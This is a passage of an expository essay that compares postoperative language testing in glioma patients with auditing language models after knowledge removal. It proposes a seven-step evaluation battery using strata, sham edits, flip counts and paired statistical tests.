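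Unlike patients, models don't get tired during testing. The young man whom Tomasino and colleagues tested during surgery fell asleep in the later rounds. *Filling the gap* (Ohy, Formentin and colleagues, 2024) warns that a long battery can make a patient's results less valid. Its own test takes 23 minutes on average and has only five items per subtest, so one mistake changes a subtest score by a fifth. A model can answer 5,000 questions on a single skill. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is less than 0.6 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for 50 questions. A model also doesn't improve by retaking a test, as long as nobody trains it on the questions. Developers therefore have little reason to use a small battery, but they still have to allow for the false alarms that many separate tests produce.

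Some developers can also use a retrained reference. Dolgova and Stich took about 26 minutes to retrain their image classifier, compared with two seconds for gradient ascent. *PreUnlearn* distinguishes between removing material that researchers added by fine-tuning and removing knowledge from the original training. For added material, a reference takes fairly little compute, because researchers can fine-tune another copy on the retain set alone, as in *Forgetting-MarI*. For knowledge from a large model's original training, they would have to repeat that training. Patients have no such reference. Healthy volunteers can show how much practice helps, but not how a patient would function after an operation that caused no collateral damage.

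On the other hand, a patient can notice and describe a problem. *Patient-reported cognitive function before and after glioma surgery* found that six months after surgery, 24% of patients with lower-grade tumors reported a clinically significant decline in their thinking and 27% reported an improvement. Such reports don't always match test results, as the epilepsy studies showed, but they can alert a doctor to problems the tests don't cover. A model may show no sign of a loss, and a user who gets one bad answer usually can't tell whether the previous version would have done better.

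The examiner also knows what life a patient hopes to return to, and can choose tests that fit it, such as translation for an interpreter. A model may serve programmers, nurses and schoolchildren at once, so the developer has to decide which uses to test, and can't assume that a rare use is unimportant to the people who depend on it.

Finally, surgeons and developers have different aims. Surgeons try to spare function, although they sometimes accept a deficit to remove more of a tumor. A developer may deliberately give up harmless knowledge, such as knowledge about the viral vectors used in gene therapy, because it is too close to something dangerous, so a lower score on such a topic is not always a mistake. Before the removal, the developer should write down which losses are acceptable, because it is tempting afterwards to call any loss intentional.

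### Recovery after glioma surgery

Many patients get better without another operation. Wilson, Lam and colleagues (2015), in *Transient aphasias after left hemisphere resective surgery*, list possible reasons: swelling near the resection goes down, regions that lost input from the removed tissue start working again, and other parts of the language network take over some of that tissue's functions.

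The rate of language problems therefore depends heavily on when doctors look for them. According to *Speech-Language Pathology-Related Disorders in Adults with Brain Tumours*, up to 73% of patients have some language impairment within 24 hours of surgery. *Beyond the cortex, early deficits, late recovery* (Nassor, Mousazadeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of awake glioma surgery with 532 patients. About a week after surgery, 2.2% to 22% of patients had deficits. At three months or later, the rate was 0% to 5.6% in the three studies that reported on whole groups of patients, and the 5.6% was one patient out of 18.

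Nassor and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, partly because the studies used different tests. The choice of test can matter as much as its timing. In Papagno and colleagues' study of the uncinate fasciculus, at three months, 47% of patients who had lost it scored below the normal cutoff for naming famous faces, compared with 10% of those who had kept it.

The definition of recovery matters too. *Longitudinal assessment of network reorganizations and language recovery in postoperative patients* found that language was worst within a month of surgery. It counted 28 of 34 patients as recovering well because they regained at least 80% of their original score within three months or 85% within six. A patient could meet that standard and still be noticeably worse than before surgery. Ohy and colleagues found no significant change in 36 patients' total scores within 48 hours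 of surgery or after 30 days, but the total combines ten subtests, from naming to drawing, so it could easily hide a loss in one of them.

*Precision in long-term language evaluation after awake brain tumor surgery* (Vogrincic, Mooijman and colleagues, 2025) tracked individual skills for a year. The table shows the estimated change from before surgery, in standard deviations, for patients with less invasive tumors in the left hemisphere.

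| Task | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| List words beginning with a given letter | −0.66 | −0.08 |
| List professions | −0.77 | −0.20 |
| Repeat sentences | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| Repeat compound words | −0.43 | −0.35 |
| Find the picture that doesn't fit in meaning | −0.02 | −0.48 |

The patients largely recovered their ability to list words and repeat sentences. They were still worse at repeating compound words, and they got worse at the picture task only after the third month. Testing them only at three months would have exaggerated the lasting harm to word listing and missed the later decline on the picture task.

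The evidence for the late decline is tentative. Of the 79 patients who started the study, only 35 took the tests at one year, and the result is barely significant (p = 0.041) and was one of many comparisons. About half of the patients with less invasive tumors had chemotherapy during that year, usually with radiotherapy, and these treatments could have caused the decline.

The same problem appears in *Reliable cognitive changes the first year following guideline-based treatment* (Rydén, Latini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 127 patients with a slower-growing type of glioma before surgery and a year later. The group averages hardly changed. On the Boston Naming Test, the average rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.60 standard deviations below the norm. But 88 healthy people also took the tests twice, and they improved by an average of 1.3 words on the naming test. After correcting for practice,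 Rydén and colleagues found that 28% of patients had declined reliably in naming, where chance alone would produce about 5%. By area, 24% declined in executive functioning, 23% in learning and memory, and 21% in language.

These figures describe the whole course of treatment, since about four in five patients had radiotherapy and about as many had chemotherapy. Having both was associated with decline in language and executive functioning. The results are still strong evidence that many patients are worse a year later, whatever the cause.

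### Recovery in models

A model does not recover with time, because its weights stay the same until someone changes them. Any recovery has to come from further training. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested how much that training restores. They made the model Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over a series of requests, then trained it briefly on one of three kinds of text. The table gives its accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning, and after the later training.

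| Removal | Later training on | Text to keep (%) | Removed text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small steps | Removed text | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 |
| Gradient ascent, steps six times larger | Removed text | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 |
| Selected weights only | Retained text | 65.5 → 55.9 → 58.3 | 78.9 → 37.8 → 46.9 |
| Selected weights only, larger steps | Unrelated text | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 |

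Training on the removed text reversed nearly all the collateral damage from gradient ascent with small steps, but it also undid the removal, so it is not a practical repair. After gradient ascent with larger steps, the same training restored almost nothing.

The last two rows are closer to what a developer might do after a removal. Training on retained or unrelated text recovered only about two points of accuracy on the retained text, a quarter of the loss in one case and 15% in the other. It also brought back four to nine points on the removed text. This training was brief, so a longer run might restore more of both. The scores pool all the retained text, so they can't show whether any particular skill came back.

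Later training can also do harm. In another run, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set left accuracy on the text to keep at 64.0%, close to the original. Training on the removed text then lowered that accuracy to 54.4%.

Accuracy right after a removal is a poor guide to whether the damage is reversible. Both gradient-ascent models in the table had lost almost all their accuracy, but only one recovered. Xu and colleagues distinguished them by measuring how far the model's average activations had moved along their two main directions of variation. On retained text, the distance was about 9 for the model that recovered and 121 for the one that did not. A developer could use this measurement to decide whether to try repairing the model or go back to the saved copy.

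Other studies of later training mostly test whether the removed material returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring it back, and points to similar sentence structure as a main cause. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports an exception: a method called JensUn kept accuracy on the removed facts at 3% after fine-tuning on unrelated data. But that comparison gives the models' general quality only before the fine-tuning, so it does not show whether any collateral losses recovered. The best available evidence therefore suggests that ordinary later training repairs a small part of the damage, but this evidence comes mainly from one study.

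### When to retest

A test in the first days after surgery can guide a patient's early care but is weak evidence of the lasting result. *Glioma surgery in eloquent areas* cautions against assuming that cognition fully recovers within three months, and Vogrincic and colleagues' results support testing at both three and twelve months. Patients who will have radiotherapy or chemotherapy should ideally take an extra test just before it starts, because its effects can't otherwise be separated from those of the operation. However, Rydén and colleagues note that this treatment often begins before a patient has fully recovered from surgery.

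Waiting will not improve a model's result, so the developer should test it immediately after the removal and again whenever someone changes the weights. Such changes include fine-tuning, another removal, and compression that stores each weight less precisely, which Xu and colleagues list among the ways removed knowledge can return. Each retest should cover both the removed material and the abilities the model was supposed to keep, because later training can change either. When a company releases the weights publicly, other people will make many of these changes, and they will need the original test questions and scores to know what their version has lost.

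## How to build a test battery for an edited model

A developer can build a test battery for an edited model in seven steps. Researchers have already tried some of these steps on edited or compressed models. The others are proposals based on the surgical and model cases.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. List what the model should lose, keep and knowingly sacrifice | Proposal, with some experimental support |
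| 2. Choose the strata | Published results for most kinds of stratum; combining them is a proposal |
| 3. Record a baseline and drop uninformative items | Routine before brain surgery; partly tested on models |
| 4. Run sham edits | Published experiments |
| 5. Ask for open answers as well as multiple choice | Published experiments |
| 6. Search for failures, then measure how common they are on fresh items | Published search methods; the fresh items are a proposal |
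| 7. Report every stratum | Proposal that uses published statistical tests |

### What to lose, keep and sacrifice

Before changing any weights, the developer should write three lists, covering the knowledge to remove, the knowledge to keep, and the harmless knowledge it is willing to lose. If the aim is to remove knowledge of how to enhance viruses, the first list might contain laboratory methods that make a virus more transmissible, the second vaccine manufacture and the treatment of influenza, and the third how gene therapists use viral vectors. Each subject on the second list also needs a limit, such as a five-point fall in its test score, beyond which the developer will not release the model. People who work in the field should check all three lists, because a virologist and a software engineer may disagree about what counts as harmless.

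A precise boundary can also improve the removal itself. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh et al., 2026) removed knowledge of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster from a small Llama model. The original model answered 51.1% of the questions it was supposed to keep answering. That fell to 23.8% after GradDiff with a simple set of training examples, but only to 45.2% with examples that marked the boundary more finely. The finer examples also left fewer of the targeted facts in the model. Most of the other methods improved too, but after RMU, every removed fact could still be recovered with at least one wording.

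### Choosing the strata

The finer examples came from SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), a benchmark and training set that Peleg and colleagues built around four topics. SUITE sorts related questions into 16 tiers by closeness to the removed topic. For the Challenger disaster, the nearest tier covers other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover other shuttles, other accidents and more distant subjects. The five farthest tiers never appear in the training examples, so they test whether protection extends beyond the subjects used in training.

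SUITE also has questions that resemble the removed material only on the surface. One asks how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters, which has the same form as a question about how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. Another asks the depth of Challenger Deep, a place on the ocean floor. These questions help detect methods that react to words instead of subjects, as some do. In one test, RMU disrupted answers whenever "Challenger" was capitalized but not when it was lowercase.

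The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.2-3B after the researchers removed all four topics in turn. The second column is the share of removed facts that the model still revealed under at least one wording.

| Version | Removed facts revealed | Nearest tier | Next ten tiers | Farthest five tiers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
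| GradDiff | 38.0 | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| Negative preference optimization | 29.0 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| JensUn | 14.0 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

MMLU scores stayed within a point of the original for every method, while scores on the nearest tier fell by 5 to 27 points. Judging by the percentages, that tier has only about 75 questions. GradDiff's loss of about 20 questions is hard to attribute to chance, but the loss of about four from JensUn++, the researchers' own method, might be noise.

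SUITE mostly covers losses of knowledge by topic. A full battery also has to cover skills, languages and conduct. For the virus removal, a developer might choose these 20 strata:

| Kind of stratum | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near topics | 4 | Vaccine manufacture |
| Middle topics | 4 | Bacterial infections |
| Far topics | 2 | European history |
| Shared words or phrasing | 2 | Computer viruses |
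| Skills that share machinery | 2 | Multistep arithmetic |
| Other languages | 2 | Vaccine questions in Spanish |
| Conduct | 3 | Needless refusals |
| Long tasks | 1 | Planning a vaccination clinic from a folder of emails |

The battery needs more than one topic at each distance, because *PreUnlearn*, which introduced the damage ratio, found that some subjects were more vulnerable than others at the same distance. It also found that some removals did broader damage than others. The skills in the fifth row depend on the method, so the developer has to choose them by checking which tasks activate the weights that the edit will change. The long task is the most speculative choice, since the main evidence for it comes from patients like those Shallice and Burgess tested with shopping errands.

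### Recording a baseline

The developer should first run the whole battery on the original model. They should save its answers along with the software and hardware settings, because changing those settings can change the answers.

The auditor can then remove questions that the original model never answers correctly, along with questions that a model could answer without the relevant knowledge, perhaps because the wording reveals the answer. One way to find the second kind is to see which questions a small model that knows little about the subject usually gets right.

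Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, go further and recommend dropping every item that is unlikely to change. They were testing quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. They had a Llama model answer the 12,032 questions of a large benchmark ten times with some randomness, and 5,604 questions had the same result every time. Removing those questions cut the test almost in half but kept 86% to 89% of the answers that changed under two kinds of compression.

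This shortcut is risky for a targeted removal. Quantization acts somewhat like random noise, so it mainly changes answers in which the model already had low confidence. A removal can erase a fact that the model had always gotten right. The developer can drop questions that the original model always gets wrong, but should keep plenty that it always gets right.

Keeping only the questions that the original model answered correctly on one occasion also creates a bias, because some of those answers were lucky and almost any change to the model will appear to lower the score. It is better to select the questions using one set of runs and take the baseline score from another. Sham edits help too, because they show how far the score falls when no capability has been removed.

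### Running sham edits

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) is a good example of how to use shams. Anand made 1,000 factual edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then tested whether the model could still judge when to believe a passage it was given. The questions covered facts that the edits had not touched, and each came with a short passage that either agreed with the model's memory or contradicted it.

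One set of edits used a cautious form of LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. The model's MMLU score stayed at 62.75%, but its perplexity tripled. Its accuracy in answering from retrieved documents that conflicted with each other fell from 59.2% to 47.1%.

To rule out other explanations for the harm, Anand used five controls:

- **No edit.** The unchanged model went through the same tests and reproduced its baseline, so the testing procedure was not creating the effect.
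- **Matched noise.** Anand added random changes of the same size to the same layers.
- **Stronger noise.** Anand repeated this at five levels of severity, to see how much harm came from general damage alone.
- **Shuffled targets.** The editing procedure was the same, but each fact got another fact's new answer.
- **Matched confidence.** Anand rescaled the unedited model's confidence by a single number to match the edited model's.

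Anand measured harm by ranking the model's decisions from most to least confident, then averaging the error rate over progressively larger sets, starting with the most confident. This average rose by 10.7 percentage points after the LoRA edits and by 0.5 points after matched noise. MEMIT edits raised it by 10.2 points while leaving MMLU at 60.5%, whereas noise strong enough to cut MMLU to 37.25% raised it by only 8.8 points. General damage therefore can't easily explain the increases after editing.

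Anand withdrew one finding because of the shuffled edits. A more aggressive form of LoRA had also made the model worse at telling the situations apart, but after 100 edits, shuffled targets had nearly the same effect. Anand concluded that the training procedure had caused the decline and left that version out of the main results.

Shams can also fail. Aggressive edits destroyed another model, but so did noise of the same size, so comparing the two was uninformative. With 1,000 edits, shuffled targets also stopped being informative because the contradictory facts broke the model. The developer should check that the model still works after the real edit and after the sham.

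For an unlearning method, a suitable sham might apply the same training, for the same number of steps, to a forget set of invented facts that the model never knew, though this design is only a proposal. Five shams are enough to show roughly how much each stratum varies, but too few to prove damage by ranking alone. If the real edit were no different from the shams, it would still have a one-in-six chance of ranking worst. The developer would need 19 shams to reduce that chance to 5%, even for a single stratum.

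Anyone comparing removal methods also needs several runs of the real removal with each method. When Anand made the same 1,000 edits to a Mistral model in three different orders, the average error rate rose by 9.0, 14.9 and 4.7 points. A decision about one finished model doesn't require repeat runs, because only that model's results matter.

### Open answers and searches

The fifth step is to have the model write answers as well as choose them. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tried 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, targeting the hazardous knowledge in the WMDP benchmark. After one of them, direct preference optimization, perplexity on harmless text from the same fields rose by a factor of about 10²⁸, which is far worse than random guessing. Yet the model lost only 6.6% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice questions about virology, college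 biology and computer security. The multiple-choice score therefore seems to have missed most of the damage, since the text and the questions covered somewhat different material but that can hardly account for such a large gap.

Multiple choice is still worth keeping because it takes little effort to run and no judgment to score. It is also useful to compare with written answers, because a model that can choose the right answer but not write it has probably kept the knowledge and lost the ability to express it.

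Fixed questions can cover only the losses that somebody anticipated, so the sixth step is an adaptive search like the one Ko and colleagues used to find knowledge holes. The search doesn't measure how often the model fails, so the developer should write new questions on each subject where it found failures, without looking at the edited model's answers. For example, if the search finds that the model can't explain how to store a flu vaccine, the developer could write 200 new questions about vaccine storage and give them to both versions of the model. If the edited model fails 60, the problem is serious. If it fails none, the true failure rate on such questions is probably below about 1.5%, and the search had found a rare exception.

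### Tools that suggest what to test

Several tools compare the original and edited models to find where they differ. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, designed one called MNEME to predict side effects without access to the data behind the edit. It works in four stages:

1. Run about 200 million tokens of general text through both models and record the activations at one layer.
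2. Train a crosscoder, a small network that describes both models' activations with a shared dictionary of about 100,000 features, using only about 100 of them at a time.
3. Compare how strongly each feature contributes in the two models, to find those that the edit weakened or strengthened.
4. Have a language model read the passages that activate each changed feature most and name the subject they share.

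Kassem and colleagues tested MNEME on three models after RMU had removed hazardous knowledge. They checked whether the subjects MNEME named were the MMLU subjects whose scores had fallen. Its accuracy was 96%, 98% and 92%, compared with 47% for random guessing. GPT-4o, which guessed which subjects were related to the removed one, also did much worse.

MNEME's results were less impressive on a model that had learned to write insecure code, which the researchers tested on the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They report an accuracy of 92.2% for MNEME, 50.0% for random guessing and 46.2% for GPT-4o, but these figures do not seem comparable. Random guessing had a precision of 100%, so every subject it picked was affected. That is possible only if all the subjects available to pick were affected, in which case accuracy is the same as recall, the share of affected subjects found.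 MNEME's precision was 91.5%, so its accuracy must also include unaffected subjects that it correctly left out. Recall gives a fairer comparison, and it was 63% for MNEME, 50% for random guessing and 46.2% for GPT-4o.

With a recall of 63%, MNEME missed more than a third of the affected subjects. In another test, on a model trained with ordinary helpful instructions, GPT-4o's guesses were slightly more accurate than MNEME (94.1% against 92.9%). Crosscoders also tend to miss features found in only one of the two models being compared, because their training favors shared features (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 2026). Knowledge that an edit has completely erased would be one of these features.

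TRIAGE, Ataee and Triantafillou's tool, measures how much an edit changed the sensitivity of the loss to each weight. It does this for the forget set, related text and general text. A big change on general text was a good indicator of broad damage. But across the 12 methods, the gap between internal changes on the forget set and on related text barely correlated (−0.13) with the corresponding gap in accuracy. The researchers therefore recommend using the tool to choose which models need more testing. The multiple-choice questions may also have missed damage that TRIAGE detected.

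A simpler approach is to compare only the models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 requests from real users and had a third model describe how the answers differed. They grouped the descriptions into hypotheses and checked each one on 500 new requests. This worked about as well as a method based on internal features. One hypothesis was that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Every time the checker found such a difference, the hypothesis was right about which model gave the harmful advice, but the checker found one in only 3.4% of the new requests.

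Neither method in that study revealed that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers. All these tools are therefore better for adding tests to a battery than for removing them. A developer can add a stratum for any unexpected subject that a tool flags, but the edit may still have damaged subjects that all of them miss.

### Item flips and paired tests

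When the results come in, the developer should look first at individual items. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, use the word "flip" for an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds pull the score in opposite directions:

change in accuracy = (gains − losses) / items

flip rate = (gains + losses) / items

If nine out of 100 answers change from right to wrong and nine others change from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 18% of the answers have flipped. Dutta and colleagues found this pattern in quantized models. On seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

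Random damage can create as many right answers as it destroys. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's first and second choices, which tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. In one quantized Llama model, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, its chance of becoming right is roughly one in three or better. Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, since some tokens become more probable as others become less so.

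Dutta and colleagues recommend using the flip rate to judge compressed models, partly because models with many flips did worse in open conversation. Kübler and colleagues object that answers also flip when the model is unchanged. They ran the same Llama model twice with identical settings, and 1.3% of its answers flipped. Changing the software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%, because rounding errors build up differently. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to count only the flips beyond those that restarts and similar changes produce.

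A high flip rate also doesn't show that a model got worse. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of the same model, with flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%. The first was as accurate as the original, but the second was clearly less accurate. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, found the same problem with Kullback–Leibler divergence. Among the 17 compressed versions of a Qwen model that stayed closest to the original, divergence correlated strongly with the number of flips (0.94) but not with overall benchmark scores.

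The direction of the flips reveals harm. McNemar's exact test uses only the items that flipped. If the edit did no net damage, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often fair coin tosses would be at least as lopsided as the observed flips.

This paired test is more sensitive than comparing two percentages because both versions of the model answer the same questions, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel out. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, for a typical compressed model, treating the two scores as independent overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. With paired tests over about 20,000 questions, they could detect a fall of only 0.3 points in a larger Llama model.

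### A worked audit

Suppose the virus battery has 100 items in each of its 20 strata. After the removal, 5 answers turn wrong and 5 turn right in each of 19 strata, so their scores don't change. In the stratum on vaccine manufacture, 14 answers turn wrong and 4 turn right, so the score falls from 82% to 72%. The total score over all 2,000 items falls by 0.5 points.

The vaccine stratum has 18 flips. The chance of getting 14 or more heads in 18 fair coin tosses is about 1.5%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, so p is about 0.03. An unpaired comparison of 82% with 72% would give a p of about 0.09.

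A p-value of 0.03 would normally count as significant, but false alarms are common across 20 tests. The simplest correction divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. The vaccine result does not meet this stricter cutoff, which would have required at least 16 of the 18 flips to be losses rather than gains.

Kübler and colleagues offer ways to combine the strata into one decision. Their pooled test adds up all the flips, here 109 losses and 99 gains, and gives a p-value of about 0.27. It detects damage spread over many strata well, but it dilutes a narrow loss just as an average does. Their max-drop test estimates how often chance alone would make the worst stratum look this bad. It suits narrow damage better, but here its p-value is still about 0.2.

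The vaccine result is a reason to test further. The developer can't conclude from it that the vaccine knowledge is intact, because 100 items are enough to detect only large losses. In a stratum with only ten flips, all ten would have to be losses to meet the corrected cutoff.

So the developer writes 400 new questions about vaccine manufacture and gives them to both versions of the model. In the edited model, 56 answers change from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. Accuracy again falls by 10 points, but the p-value is now about 0.000002. The ordinary cutoff of 0.05 applies because the developer chose this single test in advance. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 6 to 14 points, entirely above the 5-point limit from the first step, so the developer should not release this version.

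The questions have to be new. The developer picked vaccine manufacture because it had the worst result out of 20, and the worst result is usually partly due to bad luck. Combining the new answers with the old ones would let that luck skew the final estimate. If the new test had instead produced 22 losses and 18 gains, the first result would probably have been due to chance, and the developer could have ruled out a loss of much more than 4 points.

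Before attributing the drop in the vaccine score to the removal, the developer should compare that score with the scores of the sham-edited models. If those also fell by about 10 points, the training procedure is the likely cause, and a gentler version of it might help. The current edited model would still be missing vaccine knowledge.

The final report should list all 20 strata, including those that did not change. For each, it should give the original score, the number of losses and gains, a confidence interval for the net change, and the range of results from the shams. The intervals matter most for strata that seem unharmed. In a stratum with five losses and five gains, the interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 6, so the developer has not ruled out a 5-point loss. Important subjects should have 400 items from the start. Failures from the adaptive search should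 be listed separately so that readers don't mistake them for a failure rate.

### Cost, judge error and training to the battery

Generating the answers takes fairly little compute. If the developer tests the original model, the edited one, five shams and two repeats of the removal, nine models answer 2,000 items each. At 200 tokens per answer, that is 3.6 million tokens. MNEME has to process 200 million tokens with each of two models, although reading a token takes less compute than writing one. Training takes more compute than answering, because the shams and repeats require seven more runs of the removal procedure. Writing good questions also takes experts' time. A developer with little money could start with fewer shams and spend the savings on writing more items on near topics.

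Open-ended answers need a judge, usually another language model, and judges make mistakes. Random mistakes make real damage look smaller. If a judge marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right, a true fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% will look like a fall from 74% to 66%. If the mistakes are independent, about 18% of the items that did not change will also appear to flip, which makes the paired test much less sensitive.

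A judge that treats the two models differently does more harm, because it can report a loss that isn't there. For example, the judge may prefer long answers, while the edited model may give shorter ones that are still correct. The judge should not know which model wrote an answer. People should also read the flipped items, since there are few of them. The worked audit had only 18 flips on vaccine manufacture in the first test and 72 in the second.

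The developer may also train the model on the battery, on purpose or by accident, which can make a model that lost knowledge appear to have gained it. Peleg and colleagues found that a model unlearned with negative preference optimization scored 76.5% on retained questions that were part of its training, compared with 27.7% for the original model. On new questions from the same tiers, it scored 20.8%, compared with 36.0% for the original.

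Training the model on more text about vaccines is a legitimate way to protect that knowledge, but it becomes a problem when the training data includes the test questions or close copies of them.

Scores can also become too high without any training on the questions. A developer might try 50 settings for a removal and keep the one that scores best on the battery. If all 50 do equal damage and each score on a 100-item stratum has an independent random error of about 4 points, the chosen setting's score will be about 9 points too high.

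The developer should write at least two forms of the battery, use one to choose the settings, and save another for the final report. If the weights will be public, the developer can publish the first form so others can retest their own versions. An outside evaluator could keep a third form secret, with a few strata that the developer doesn't know about, and write new items for it after each release.
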